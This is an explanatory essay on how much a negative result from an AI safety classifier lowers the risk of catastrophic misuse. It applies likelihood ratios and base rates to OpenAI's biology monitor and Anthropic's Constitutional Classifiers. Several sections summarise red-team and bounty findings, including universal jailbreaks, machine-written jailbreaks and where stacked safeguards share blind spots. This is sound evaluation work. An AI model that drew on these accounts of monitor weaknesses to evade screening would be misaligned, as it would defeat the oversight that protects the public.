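# How much risk of catastrophic AI misuse remains after a safety classifier finds nothing

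## What a negative result does to a probability

Companies that offer AI systems to the public check the traffic for misuse, much of it by machine. A classifier reads a request, an answer or the record of a whole account, and either flags it or lets it pass. A *screen* is one such classifier or a chain of them. This section is about screening for catastrophic misuse, above all help with making a biological weapon. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the policies behind these precautions, in which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish thresholds of dangerous capability and call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. In 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" threshold for biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had.

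Most people use these systems for harmless purposes, so nearly everything passes the classifier. In medical testing, a pass is called a *negative result*, meaning that the test did not find what it was designed to detect. Three rates determine how much a negative result should lower the estimated probability of misuse: how often the classifier misses misuse, how often it flags harmless items, and how common misuse was to begin with.

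A safety classifier protects directly only when it flags something, because the system can then withhold the answer, or the company can review the account and close it. When the classifier passes a request, the answer goes out as it would have without screening, and anyone who was planning an attack is still planning it. A pass can only provide information about the risk.

### Two error rates and their ratio

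*Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of real misuse that the screen flags, and the *miss rate* is one minus sensitivity. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the screen flags, and *specificity* is one minus that rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that watch AI models (not their users) for misbehaviour, scores monitors on their miss rate and false-positive rate, which it calls the false alarm rate.

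*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) arranges the numbers in a way that suits the question of passes. It treats a guardrail as a function that returns 1 for "block" and 0 for "pass", and it measures how often malicious queries get a 0 and how often benign queries get a 0. Dividing the first of these by the second gives the *negative likelihood ratio*, or LR−:

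$$\text{LR}^- = \frac{\text{miss rate}}{\text{specificity}} = \frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

The ratio is 1 if misuse passes as often as harmless use does, in which case a pass carries no information, and 0 if misuse never passes. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, a note on statistics for doctors, count a ratio below 0.1 as strong evidence against a disease "in most circumstances". Their example uses a history of heavy smoking as a test for obstructive airway disease. The test almost never raises a false alarm, since 98.6% of people without the disease had no such history, but neither did 71.6% of the patients who had it. The ratio is 71.6/98.6, or 0.73, so learning that a patient never smoked heavily does little to rule out the disease.

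Bayes' rule turns the ratio into an update. Write $M$ for misuse and $H$ for harmless use. The probability of each, given a pass, is

$$P(M \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(\text{pass})}, \qquad P(H \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(\text{pass})}$$

Divide the first by the second and $P(\text{pass})$ cancels. On the left stand the odds of misuse after the pass (odds are the probability that something is so, divided by the probability that it is not). On the right stand the odds before it, multiplied by the miss rate over the specificity:

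$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{LR}^-$$

When a probability is small, it is almost equal to the odds (Habibzadeh, 2025, *Diagnostic tests performance indices*). For something as rare as one in a million, you can therefore multiply the probability directly by LR− to update it after a negative result.

Developers keep false positives rare because each one annoys a harmless user or takes up a reviewer's time. Specificity is therefore close to 1, and LR− is close to the miss rate. With a miss rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LR− is 0.1/0.999, or 0.1001. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it would still be only 0.105. Cutting false positives by a factor of ten helps users, but it hardly changes how much a negative result lowers the probability of misuse.

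The odds form also separates how good a screen is from where it is used. Szolovits (1999), in *Detectors should be characterized by likelihood ratios, not posterior probabilities*, urged designers of intrusion-detection software to make this separation. A designer, he argued, can estimate how much more likely an alarm is during an attack than otherwise, but doesn't know where customers will install the detector and so can't say how likely an attack is once the alarm sounds. In his example, the detector has a ratio of 100 to 1. If it sounds on a student's home computer, where the odds against an intrusion start at 10,000 to 1, the chance of a real attack is about 1%. If it sounds on a staff machine that hackers have just threatened, the chance is about 98%. The starting odds matter in the same way when a screen finds nothing. A pass from a screen with an LR− of 0.1 lowers the probability of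 guilt from one in a million to one in ten million for one account, but from 50% to about 9% for an account that investigators already suspected.

All this assumes that LR− is known and fixed, but it may differ between novices and experts, and it can change as attackers learn to evade the classifier. The estimate of LR− can also be imprecise. *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems* (Flater, 2019) reports the ratio for a test that found one of ten true cases and raised no false alarms among ninety others. The estimate is 0.900, with a 95% interval from 0.664 to 1.022. Because the interval includes 1, the data can't rule out that a negative result from this test leaves the probability unchanged.

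### Ten misusers among ten million accounts

Suppose, as an invented example, that a service has 10 million accounts and that ten of the holders are planning grave misuse. The screen judges whole accounts. Its sensitivity is 0.9 and its false-positive rate 0.1%. People who work such problems in percentages tend to forget how rare the thing is that they are looking for, and *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) describes a known remedy, which is to work in counts:

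| | Planning grave misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| Passed | 1 | 9,989,990 | 9,989,991 |
| Total | 10 | 9,999,990 | 10,000,000 |

The screen flags about 10,000 accounts, nine of which belong to misusers, so a reviewer must check about 1,100 flagged accounts for each misuser found. We expect one misuser among the accounts that pass. The *false omission rate*, the share of passed accounts that belong to misusers, is therefore one in 9,989,991, or about 1 in 10 million. The odds form gives the same answer faster, by multiplying the prior odds of one in a million by a likelihood ratio of about 0.1.

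Now ask about the whole service. The screen misses each misuser with a chance of one in ten, and "one expected" is an average over luckier and unluckier outcomes. If rare events occur independently and one expects $\lambda$ of them, the Poisson distribution puts the chance of none at $e^{-\lambda}$. For $\lambda = 1$ that is 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one misuser passed. (With exactly ten misusers, the figure is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. The Poisson figure suits the more realistic case in which ten is itself an average.)

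The figures of 1 in 10 million and 63% are both correct for the same screen on the same day. The first is the risk from any one account that passed, and the second is the risk from all the accounts that passed, taken together. A company that quotes the first figure to show that its service is safe is describing individual customers, but the public has reason to care about the combined risk.

The 63% chance of at least one miss assumes that the ten misusers' results are independent. If they all read the same forum and use the same trick, they may all get through or all be caught. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all ten get through and a 90% chance that none does. The expected number of misses is still one, but the chance of at least one falls to 10%, and if any misuser gets through, all ten do.

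Changing the sensitivity, with everything else in the invented example fixed, moves the figures like this:

| Sensitivity | Misusers expected among the passes | Chance for a given passed account | Chance that at least one misuser passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 10 | 1 in 1 million | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 in 2 million | 99% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 in 10 million | 63% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 million | 10% |
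| 0.999 | 0.01 | 1 in 1 billion | 1% |

Every entry in the third column looks negligible, including the one for no screen at all. Misuse is so rare that its probability was already 1 in a million before screening, and the negative result reduced it tenfold, to 1 in 10 million. If a screen flagged accounts at random, 99.9999% of the accounts it passed would still be harmless.

In real tests, too, the reliability of a negative result depends on how rare the condition is. *Diagnostic tests 2* (Altman and Bland, 1994) describes a liver scan used in a clinic where three in four patients had an abnormality. A normal scan was right for 54 of 81 patients, or 67%. If only one in four patients had an abnormality, a normal result from the same scan, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would be right 95% of the time.

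The lie detector is the nearest precedent for a screen that looks for a few dangerous people in a large harmless group. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of US government practice, gives a hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, who take a polygraph test more accurate than the evidence supports. At a strict setting, meant to catch most spies, 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail, and 2 spies pass. A lenient setting, meant to spare loyal employees, fails only 39 of them but passes 8 spies. The lenient setting classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without testing would be right for 99.9%. These figures give an LR− of about 0.24 at the strict setting and 0.80 at the lenient one. Passing the lenient test lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,250.

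Officials in several agencies nonetheless believed that anyone who passed a polygraph was "cleared", and the National Research Council called that belief a danger to national security. The officials already knew that very few employees are spies, and a negative result added little to that knowledge. The council feared that agencies would relax their other precautions after a negative result. An AI classifier may be far more sensitive than a polygraph, which would make its passes more informative. But no one can judge its sensitivity from the share of passes that turn out to be harmless, because that share is high either way.

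### What to count

The example counted accounts. Counting exchanges (one request and its answer), a person's whole attempt, or years of operation would have given quite different numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft flying continuously would take 114,155 years to reach a billion hours, while a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year (an invented figure) would take twenty.

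Base rates also depend on the unit counted and on what one means by misuse. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misconduct before it happens, assumes that 8% of cases are bad. It takes this figure from the rate of malicious user queries, its closest proxy. Because that rate counts queries and covers many kinds of malice, it can't be applied to accounts whose holders plan mass murder. *PreAct-Bench* requires a useful monitor to miss at most 25% of bad cases and to be right in at least 70% of its flags. A monitor that just met both requirements would have an LR− of about 0.26. At a base rate of 8%, about 2% of the cases it passed would be bad. At a base rate of one in a million, about 1 in 3.9 million of them would be.

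Changing the unit from single exchanges to whole plots causes the most error in the miss rate. Suppose, in another invented case, that a screen misses 10% of dangerous exchanges and that a plot needs answers to five dangerous questions. If the first flag permanently closes the account and the misses are independent, only one plot in 100,000 gets all five answers. If a disguise that works on one question works on all of them, one plot in ten gets all five. If a flag blocks only the single answer and the user can rephrase, ten independent tries at a question get at least one past the screen 65% of the time. A 10% miss rate per exchange is compatible with all three cases, but a developer needs to know how many attempted plots get through.

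Szolovits combines classifiers by multiplying their likelihood ratios, so two with an LR− of 0.1 each would give 0.01. This works only if their errors are independent. If the second misses everything the first misses, it adds nothing. Repeated passes by one person may not be independent either. The National Research Council thought that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for some 15 years, would probably have passed three polygraph tests in that time. Even if the errors were independent, a spy would pass three tests about half the time at a miss rate of 0.8.

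The base rate and miss rate must use the same unit, so the unit has to be chosen first. For catastrophic misuse, the best unit is a person's whole attempt, counted over a year.

### From a missed attempt to expected harm

The 63% was the chance that a misuser passed. It was not the chance of a catastrophe, since most people who set out to make a weapon fail, with or without an AI system. *Residual risk*, the harm to expect from misuse with the screen in place, takes in the rest:

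$$\text{residual risk} = \text{attempts} \times \text{miss rate} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage}$$

Anterola and colleagues use the same product, without the miss rate, for misuse in general: attempts per year, times the probability of success, times the harm per success. Murray and colleagues split the first term into the number of people who try and the number of tries each makes in a year, which helps when a blocked user can come back. *Uplift* is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using the AI system. Some attackers would have succeeded without the system, so an estimate of the harm due to the system alone should use uplift in place of the probability of success. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) makes an attacker's chance of causing harm depend on how much time they invest. Multiplying by the miss rate assumes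 that a flag ends the attempt, which overstates the screen's effect if the person can open a second account or switch to another company's model.

In the invented example, with ten attempts a year and a miss rate of 0.1, an average of one attempt a year gets through. If one in a thousand of those succeeds because of the system's help, and a success kills 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 100 a year. That average reflects about a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of 100,000 deaths, and otherwise none.

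Each factor is uncertain for a different reason. The number of attempts is uncertain because people hide them, and the record of past biological attacks is very short. The miss rate is uncertain because a missed attempt looks like ordinary traffic in the log, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) identified no existing monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a limit on missed detections. The chance of success is uncertain because, as Anterola and colleagues note, nobody has observed the full chain from idea to release, so the figures rest on expert judgement. The damage is uncertain because casualties have to be estimated for an event that has not happened.

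Estimates for cyber attacks are easier to check, because breach reports and similar records can expose a bad one. In biology, Anterola and colleagues find no outcomes to test a model against. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years does at least set an upper bound, but the true risk could be far below it. If the number of attempts and the chance of success in the invented example could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the expected toll could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000 deaths a year.

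Of the four factors, the miss rate is the one a developer can begin to measure in-house, by running known examples of misuse through the screen and counting how many pass. OpenAI has published such figures for its two-stage biology monitor.

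## OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor: from published recall to a likelihood ratio

In 2026 OpenAI reported that the biology monitor for its GPT-5.6 models had a recall of 94.8% on a test set of high-risk material, so it missed 5.2% of that set. OpenAI did not report a corresponding false-positive rate, but if the monitor rarely flags harmless traffic, LR− is also about 0.05, and a pass divides the odds of misuse by about 19. OpenAI gave more detail about an earlier version of the monitor, enough to show how to get from recall to a likelihood ratio and which steps depend on the test set.

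The earlier version guarded ChatGPT agent, a form of the chatbot that can browse the web and run programs for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a fast topic classifier that checks all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers, for content related to biology. The classifier passes only what it flags to a reasoning monitor, a slower language model that works through a problem before it answers. The monitor places the content in OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats, and the system blocks whatever is too dangerous to show.

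OpenAI activated the same biology safeguards for GPT-5 a month later, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two-stage design, now with extra classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it writes. The card rates the reasoning monitor as comparable to the one for GPT-5.5.

For the 2025 version OpenAI published recall and *precision*, the share of flags that are correct:

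| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tell biology from everything else | Tell dangerous biology from other biology |
| Test set | Prompts and answers that resemble real traffic, with synthetic labels | Deliberately hard prompts and answers, with labels by biology experts |
| Recall | 0.960 | 0.838 |
| Precision | 0.737 | 0.647 |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to find at least 95% of biology content. About a quarter of what it flags is not biology, but each mistake only uses the computing time of a second check. The hard set for the reasoning monitor included borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology, as well as successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

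"Dangerous" here describes the content, not the person. OpenAI's high-risk category covers help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent, even when the purpose is a vaccine. A flag on a vaccine researcher can therefore count as correct. Treating all such content as misuse is a simplification, but the published figures don't allow a finer distinction.

### From precision to a false-positive rate

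Calculating LR− requires the monitor's specificity, but OpenAI published its precision instead. Converting precision to specificity requires knowing what share of the test set was misuse.

The reasoning monitor's recall of 0.838 and precision of 64.7% imply different false-positive rates depending on how much of the test set was dangerous. If 100 of 1,000 items were dangerous, the monitor flagged about 84 of them and raised about 130 flags in all. The other flags, about 46, fell on the 900 harmless items, a false-positive rate of 5.1%. If 500 of the 1,000 were dangerous, it flagged 419 of them and raised about 648 flags in all. The other flags, about 229, fell on the 500 harmless items, a false-positive rate of 46%.

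Write $r$ for recall, $p$ for precision and $\pi$ for the share of the test set that is misuse. Then

$$\text{false-positive rate} = r \times \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

OpenAI did not publish $\pi$. The table works out LR− for several possible values (own arithmetic from OpenAI's recall and precision):

| Share of misuse in the test set | False-positive rate | Specificity | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|
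| 10% | 5.1% | 0.949 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 19.6% | 0.804 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 45.7% | 0.543 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 68.6% | 0.314 | 0.52 |

If misuse made up 64.7% of the set, the same as the monitor's precision, LR− would be 1, because flags placed at random would be right just as often. LR− can't fall below the miss rate, 0.162, however rare misuse was in the set.

So the published pair of numbers is compatible with either a fairly informative pass or a weak one. This uncertainty matters less for traffic as a whole. The harmless items in the hard set were included because they resemble dangerous ones, whereas most harmless traffic is about topics like spreadsheets and holiday plans and never reaches the reasoning monitor. Specificity over all traffic should therefore be close to 1 whatever $\pi$ was. If the recall carries over, a pass by the reasoning monitor divides the odds of misuse by about six.

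The choice of row matters once you know that somebody is asking borderline questions about viruses. The right comparison is then with harmless people who ask such questions, and the monitor may flag many of them too. With the 50% row, a pass divides the odds by little more than three. The screen's LR− therefore depends on which group of harmless users you compare the misuser with.

Precision carries over from the test to real use even less well. If one biology conversation in 1,000 were misuse (an invented rate) and the false-positive rate were 5.1%, fewer than 2% of the monitor's flags would be correct, compared with 64.7% in the test.

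### Two stages in a row

The system blocks dangerous content only if the topic classifier sends it to the reasoning monitor and the monitor then flags it.

Out of 1,000 dangerous items, the topic classifier misses 40, and the reasoning monitor would miss 162 if it saw them all. The system therefore misses 162 if those 162 include all of the 40, and 202 if the two groups don't overlap. The combined miss rate must be between 0.162 and 0.202, and is 0.196 if the two stages' errors are independent. The range is narrow because the topic classifier misses so few items. Adding the two miss rates gives a single cautious estimate.

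This calculation uses the topic classifier's recall of 0.960, which OpenAI measured on all biology content, most of which is presumably schoolwork and medical questions. Recall on dangerous biology could be higher, because such content is technical and specific, or lower, because the person asking has a reason to disguise it. If the classifier missed 20% of dangerous content (again an invented figure), the combined miss rate would lie between 0.20 and 0.36.

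For GPT-5.6, OpenAI avoided this difficulty by testing the stages together and reporting their combined recall, the 94.8% given above. The measured miss rate was therefore about 5%, compared with about 18% a year earlier, but OpenAI used a different test set in 2026, so easier examples may explain some or all of the drop.

### Layers that back each other up

Besides running the monitor, OpenAI trains the model to refuse help with weapons and to give only general answers on dual-use topics (those with both peaceful and harmful applications). A dangerous answer has to get past both the training and the monitor, so a second layer can only help.

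OpenAI tested the training on difficult prompts from red teamers (people it had authorised to attack the system) with PhDs relevant to biosafety. The model responded safely to 87.9% of the prompts. At that rate, 121 out of 1,000 such prompts would get an unsafe answer if the training were the only safeguard.

How many of those 121 answers does the monitor then miss? If it misses them at its usual rate, between 0.162 and 0.202, then 20 to 24 get out, or about 2% of the original 1,000. But perhaps whatever fooled the model also fools the monitor. The monitor's misses could include every one of the 121, and in that case 12% get out. With specificity close to 1, an answer that has come through both layers lowers the odds of misuse by a factor of about 50 in one case and about 8 in the other. Nothing in the separate scores of the two layers favours either figure. (In principle the overlap could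 also be smaller than chance, down to none at all, if the monitor happened to be strongest exactly where the model is weakest.)

The 2% figure needs *conditional independence*. Among dangerous prompts, learning that one has got past the model must not change the chance that the monitor misses it:

$$P(\text{both miss} \mid M) = P(\text{model misses} \mid M) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid M)$$

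Refusals and flags only need to be conditionally independent, meaning independent within the dangerous content. Across all traffic they will be correlated, because both respond to dangerous content, and this is not a problem. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two classifiers requires the same conditional independence.

Conditional independence can easily fail without any design flaw, because some prompts are harder than others for both layers. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of the 1,000 prompts are well disguised and the rest are plain. The model and the monitor each miss 80 of the disguised prompts. Of the 900 plain ones, the model misses 41 and the monitor misses 120, which keeps the totals near the published ones. Within each group, the errors are fully independent. Then 64 disguised prompts and about 5 plain ones get past both layers, roughly 7% of the total. Multiplying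 the overall miss rates would predict about 24 prompts, so the actual number is nearly three times as high. The prompts that get past the model are mostly disguised ones, which the monitor usually misses too.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 allow a rough check on how much real errors overlap. Besides the overall recall, it gave separate figures for prompts and for generations (the model's answers), and it did so for cybersecurity as well as biology. It did not explain how it calculated the overall figure. In both fields that figure is higher than either of its parts, so it can't be an average of the two. The natural reading is that an example counts as caught if the monitor flags the prompt or the answer. On that reading, the misses compare as follows (the last two rows are own arithmetic):

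| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in the prompt | 12.3% | 25.1% |
| Missed in the answer | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Missed overall | 5.2% | 19.4% |
| Missed overall if errors were independent | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| Missed overall if errors overlapped completely | 10.3% | 20.2% |

In biology, the answer check misses 10.3% of all examples but about 42% of those the prompt check has already missed. The system therefore misses four times as many examples as it would if the two checks' misses were independent. In cybersecurity, the prompt check also misses nearly every example that the answer check misses, so using both checks catches almost no more than checking the answer alone.

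Two checks by the same monitor probably share more errors than a monitor shares with the model it watches. OpenAI also trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers, which it says is to "decorrelate our safeguards". This removes one cause of shared errors, but the layers are all built on language models, so a disguise that works on one may work on the next. Anthropic, which also stacks classifiers, has the same problem. A developer could measure the overlap by running the same prompts through the model and the monitor and counting those that get past both.

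Even if we knew how much the two layers' misses overlap, the 2% would still combine rates measured on different kinds of prompts. The 0.879 comes from red teamers' prompts, and the 0.838 comes from a collection of old jailbreaks and borderline cases. Combining them gives a rate that doesn't apply to any actual group of users. OpenAI also tested the model on a filtered sample of risky prompts that resemble production traffic, and the model answered 96.9% of them safely. With that score in place of 0.879, the share that gets past both layers drops to about 0.5% or 0.6% if the layers are independent, and to at most 3.1% if the monitor misses every case the model misses.

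### What a hard test set does to the miss rate

A medical test usually finds advanced disease more easily than early disease, so its sensitivity depends on which patients the researchers enrol. Doctors call this a *spectrum effect*, and it is very large in refusal scores for AI models. The table gives OpenAI's reported figures for the share of dangerous biology requests that two of its models failed to refuse in three tests. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the three GPT-5.6 models, and GPT-6 Astra is its more capable successor.

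| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe requests from red-teaming, real traffic and synthetic data | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Severe requests inside machine-written jailbreaks | 89.7% | 1.8% |
| Requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse | 33.8% | 17.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol fails on one request in 18 or on nine in ten, depending on who wrote the requests. OpenAI expected the poor result on the machine-written jailbreaks because it had told the attacking models to beat earlier GPT models. It also warns that the scores don't represent real traffic. Astra did much better on those jailbreaks partly because it was trained against similar attacks, although half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training.

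The bottom row is not quite comparable with the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the models with safeguards in place, while the other two tests measured the model alone. It also used its own standard for what a model should refuse, and it noted that when GPT-5.6 Sol did not refuse, its answers varied in how risky they were. But SecureBio measured how often harmless requests got through as well as harmful ones, so LR− can be calculated without guessing the make-up of the test set. Harmless requests got through 99% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 95.3% for Astra, which gives an LR− of 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.18 for Astra.

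There is a good case that the hard test set makes OpenAI's biology monitor look worse than it is. The set includes jailbreaks that OpenAI picked because an earlier version of the monitor had missed them, so that version would score zero on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old version missed 5% of all misuse, and that the new one catches 80% of those cases and 99% of everything else. The new version's recall over all misuse is then 98%. On a test set made up half of old misses and half of other cases, its recall would be 89.5%, and its miss rate would be about five times its true rate. The borderline cases also make the monitor look worse, because recall counts a miss on a doubtful question about lab technique the same as a miss on a plan for a weapon, and experts may disagree about whether the doubtful question was dangerous at all. Most people who try to misuse a chatbot are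 also probably not skilled at it, and the ChatGPT agent model failed only a quarter as often on the production-like prompts as on those from the expert red teamers.

However, a hard test set is only as hard as the attacks its makers know about. It can't include misuse that nobody noticed, and the developers had a chance to work on the old misses that OpenAI could include. OpenAI describes the 2026 test set as a mixture of borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that its own investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples covering behaviour it had not seen in production. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but the mixture is unlikely to match what real attackers do.

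Outside testers kept finding attacks that were not in anyone's test set. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks (methods that work on most dangerous questions in a field) that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. In its tests of GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. It had help that a real attacker would lack, including access to the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI worked to block these jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

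I think people who call the published miss rates too high and people who call them too low are both right, but about different users. For a novice who asks plainly, the 2025 estimate of 16% to 20% is probably too high, and the 2026 estimate of 5% may be too. For someone with a working universal jailbreak, all of these estimates are far too low, because nearly every request will pass. The risk for the service as a whole depends on the average miss rate across everyone who attempts grave misuse, and a few skilled attackers can account for most of that average. If, to use invented figures, one attacker in ten had a jailbreak that always worked and the monitor caught 95% of the requests from the other nine, the average miss rate would be 14.5%, with about two thirds of that coming from the one with the jailbreak. Even if the monitor caught every request from the other nine, the average would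 still be 10%. These rates are all for single exchanges, and repeated tries and account bans change the rate for a whole attempt.

Red-teaming is the obvious way to learn about skilled attackers, but its results must yield a rate. For ChatGPT agent, 16 experts sent OpenAI 179 submissions, 16 of which scored above its internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either patched these or decided on review that the content was allowed. Dividing 16 by 179 does not give a miss rate, because the experts submitted only conversations that they thought were unsafe or worth a second look. The count therefore omits most of the attacks that the safeguards stopped.

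## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: what very few observed failures can show

In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that red teamers had made about 198,000 attempts against its newest classifier system and had found one serious way through. When Anthropic tested one part of the system on a stored collection of old attacks, that part missed about 1.4% of them. This is about 2,800 times one in 198,000, the miss rate that the red-teaming result might seem to imply. If the miss rate were that low, a pass would all but rule out misuse.

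### How the system works and how often it flags

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may discuss. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not (Anthropic's blog post of the same title, 2025). A language model uses the rules to write many sample requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output.

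*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer system, which evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it. Its first stage is a *linear probe*, which scores how harmful the exchange looks by taking a weighted sum of Claude's activations, the internal numbers Claude computes as it writes. Claude computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can run on every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier (a separate, small language model) also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

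Anthropic tried this on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a shadow deployment where the classifiers ran alongside the live service without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

Almost all traffic is harmless, so even if every flag was a mistake, the false-positive rate was about 0.05%. Specificity is therefore about 99.95% or higher, and LR− nearly equals the miss rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) calls the 0.05% an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. The 0.38% is an unreliable baseline because it was a statistically insignificant rise in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system refused 0.073% of production traffic.

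We can't infer anything about the miss rate from the flag rate, because a system that flagged exchanges at random could have the same flag rate.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Anthropic offered bounties of up to $35,000 for attacks that got past its safeguards. Participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tried to find a single method that would make the guarded model answer all of them. A language model graded each answer against a checklist based on an unguarded model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues define a *high-risk vulnerability* as any attack that gets the guarded model to answer more than five of the eight questions, with each of those answers scoring at least half as high as the unguarded model's. An attempt is one query to the guarded model.

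Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. The table compares it with the older system and two intermediate designs (the intervals are own arithmetic):

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
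| Two such classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, so they assume that discoveries are independent. For the production system, the upper end is 5.6 expected vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, the rate at which participants would find one or none only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is 0.025 expected vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts, the rate at which they would find one or more only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 220 times the lower.

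More attempts would not have narrowed that ratio. One event in a thousand attempts and one event in a billion both give a 220-fold range, because the number of events determines the relative precision. Flater gives a similar example from medical testing. If a test is positive only once, and that patient does have the disease, the 95% interval for the share of positive results that are correct runs from 0.03 to 1.00, no matter how many people took the test.

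The production system's discovery rate is 3.7 times lower than the older system's, but their intervals overlap. Overlap doesn't settle the matter, since two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. A direct comparison starts from the 14 vulnerabilities found in both rounds together. If the two systems were equally robust, each of the 14 would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the production round, because that round had 22% of the attempts. The chance that at most one of them did is

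$$p = 0.778^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times 0.778^{13} \approx 0.15$$

So two equally robust systems would produce a gap this large, in this direction, about one time in seven. If the one successful red teamer had given up a day earlier, the count would have been zero and $p$ would have been 0.04, which many researchers would call significant. The result depends too much on one person to support the claim that the new system is more robust than the old one.

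The evidence is somewhat better for judging the request and answer together, which all three newer systems do. Participants found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on those systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one, and the same calculation gives a $p$ of about 0.045. But this pools three different systems, and the choice to pool them came after seeing the results.

### When nobody finds anything

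No attack on the production system answered all eight questions with half the unguarded model's detail. For a count of zero there is a shortcut called the *rule of three*. If each try succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of no success in $n$ independent tries is $(1-q)^n$. Set this equal to 5% and solve for $q$:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

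With no success in 198,000 attempts, the upper limit on $q$, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 3/198,000, or about 1 in 66,000. If $q$ were higher, there would have been a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Anthropic's first bounty, for a prototype of the first version, shows why the upper limit on the failure rate matters more than a count of zero failures. Anthropic reported that 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours on it and none found a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as one per 1,000 hours. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration, in which 339 people with some success at jailbreaking spent about 3,700 hours. That rate would produce between three and four universal jailbreaks in 3,700 hours, on average. Participants found one, plus another that Anthropic considered borderline. This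 is consistent with the result of the first bounty, although the questions differed between the two tests and the classifiers may have differed too.

The demonstration also shows a weakness in the rule of three, which assumes that the chance of success stays constant. But participants learn as they go, and Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, and four people did in the last two, so an upper limit calculated on day five would have been too low for days six and seven.

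The limit also applies only to people like those who took part. In the bounty for the two-stage system without a probe, 569,000 attempts produced no method that answered every question, which puts the upper limit at about 1 in 190,000. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report Anthropic published in August 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

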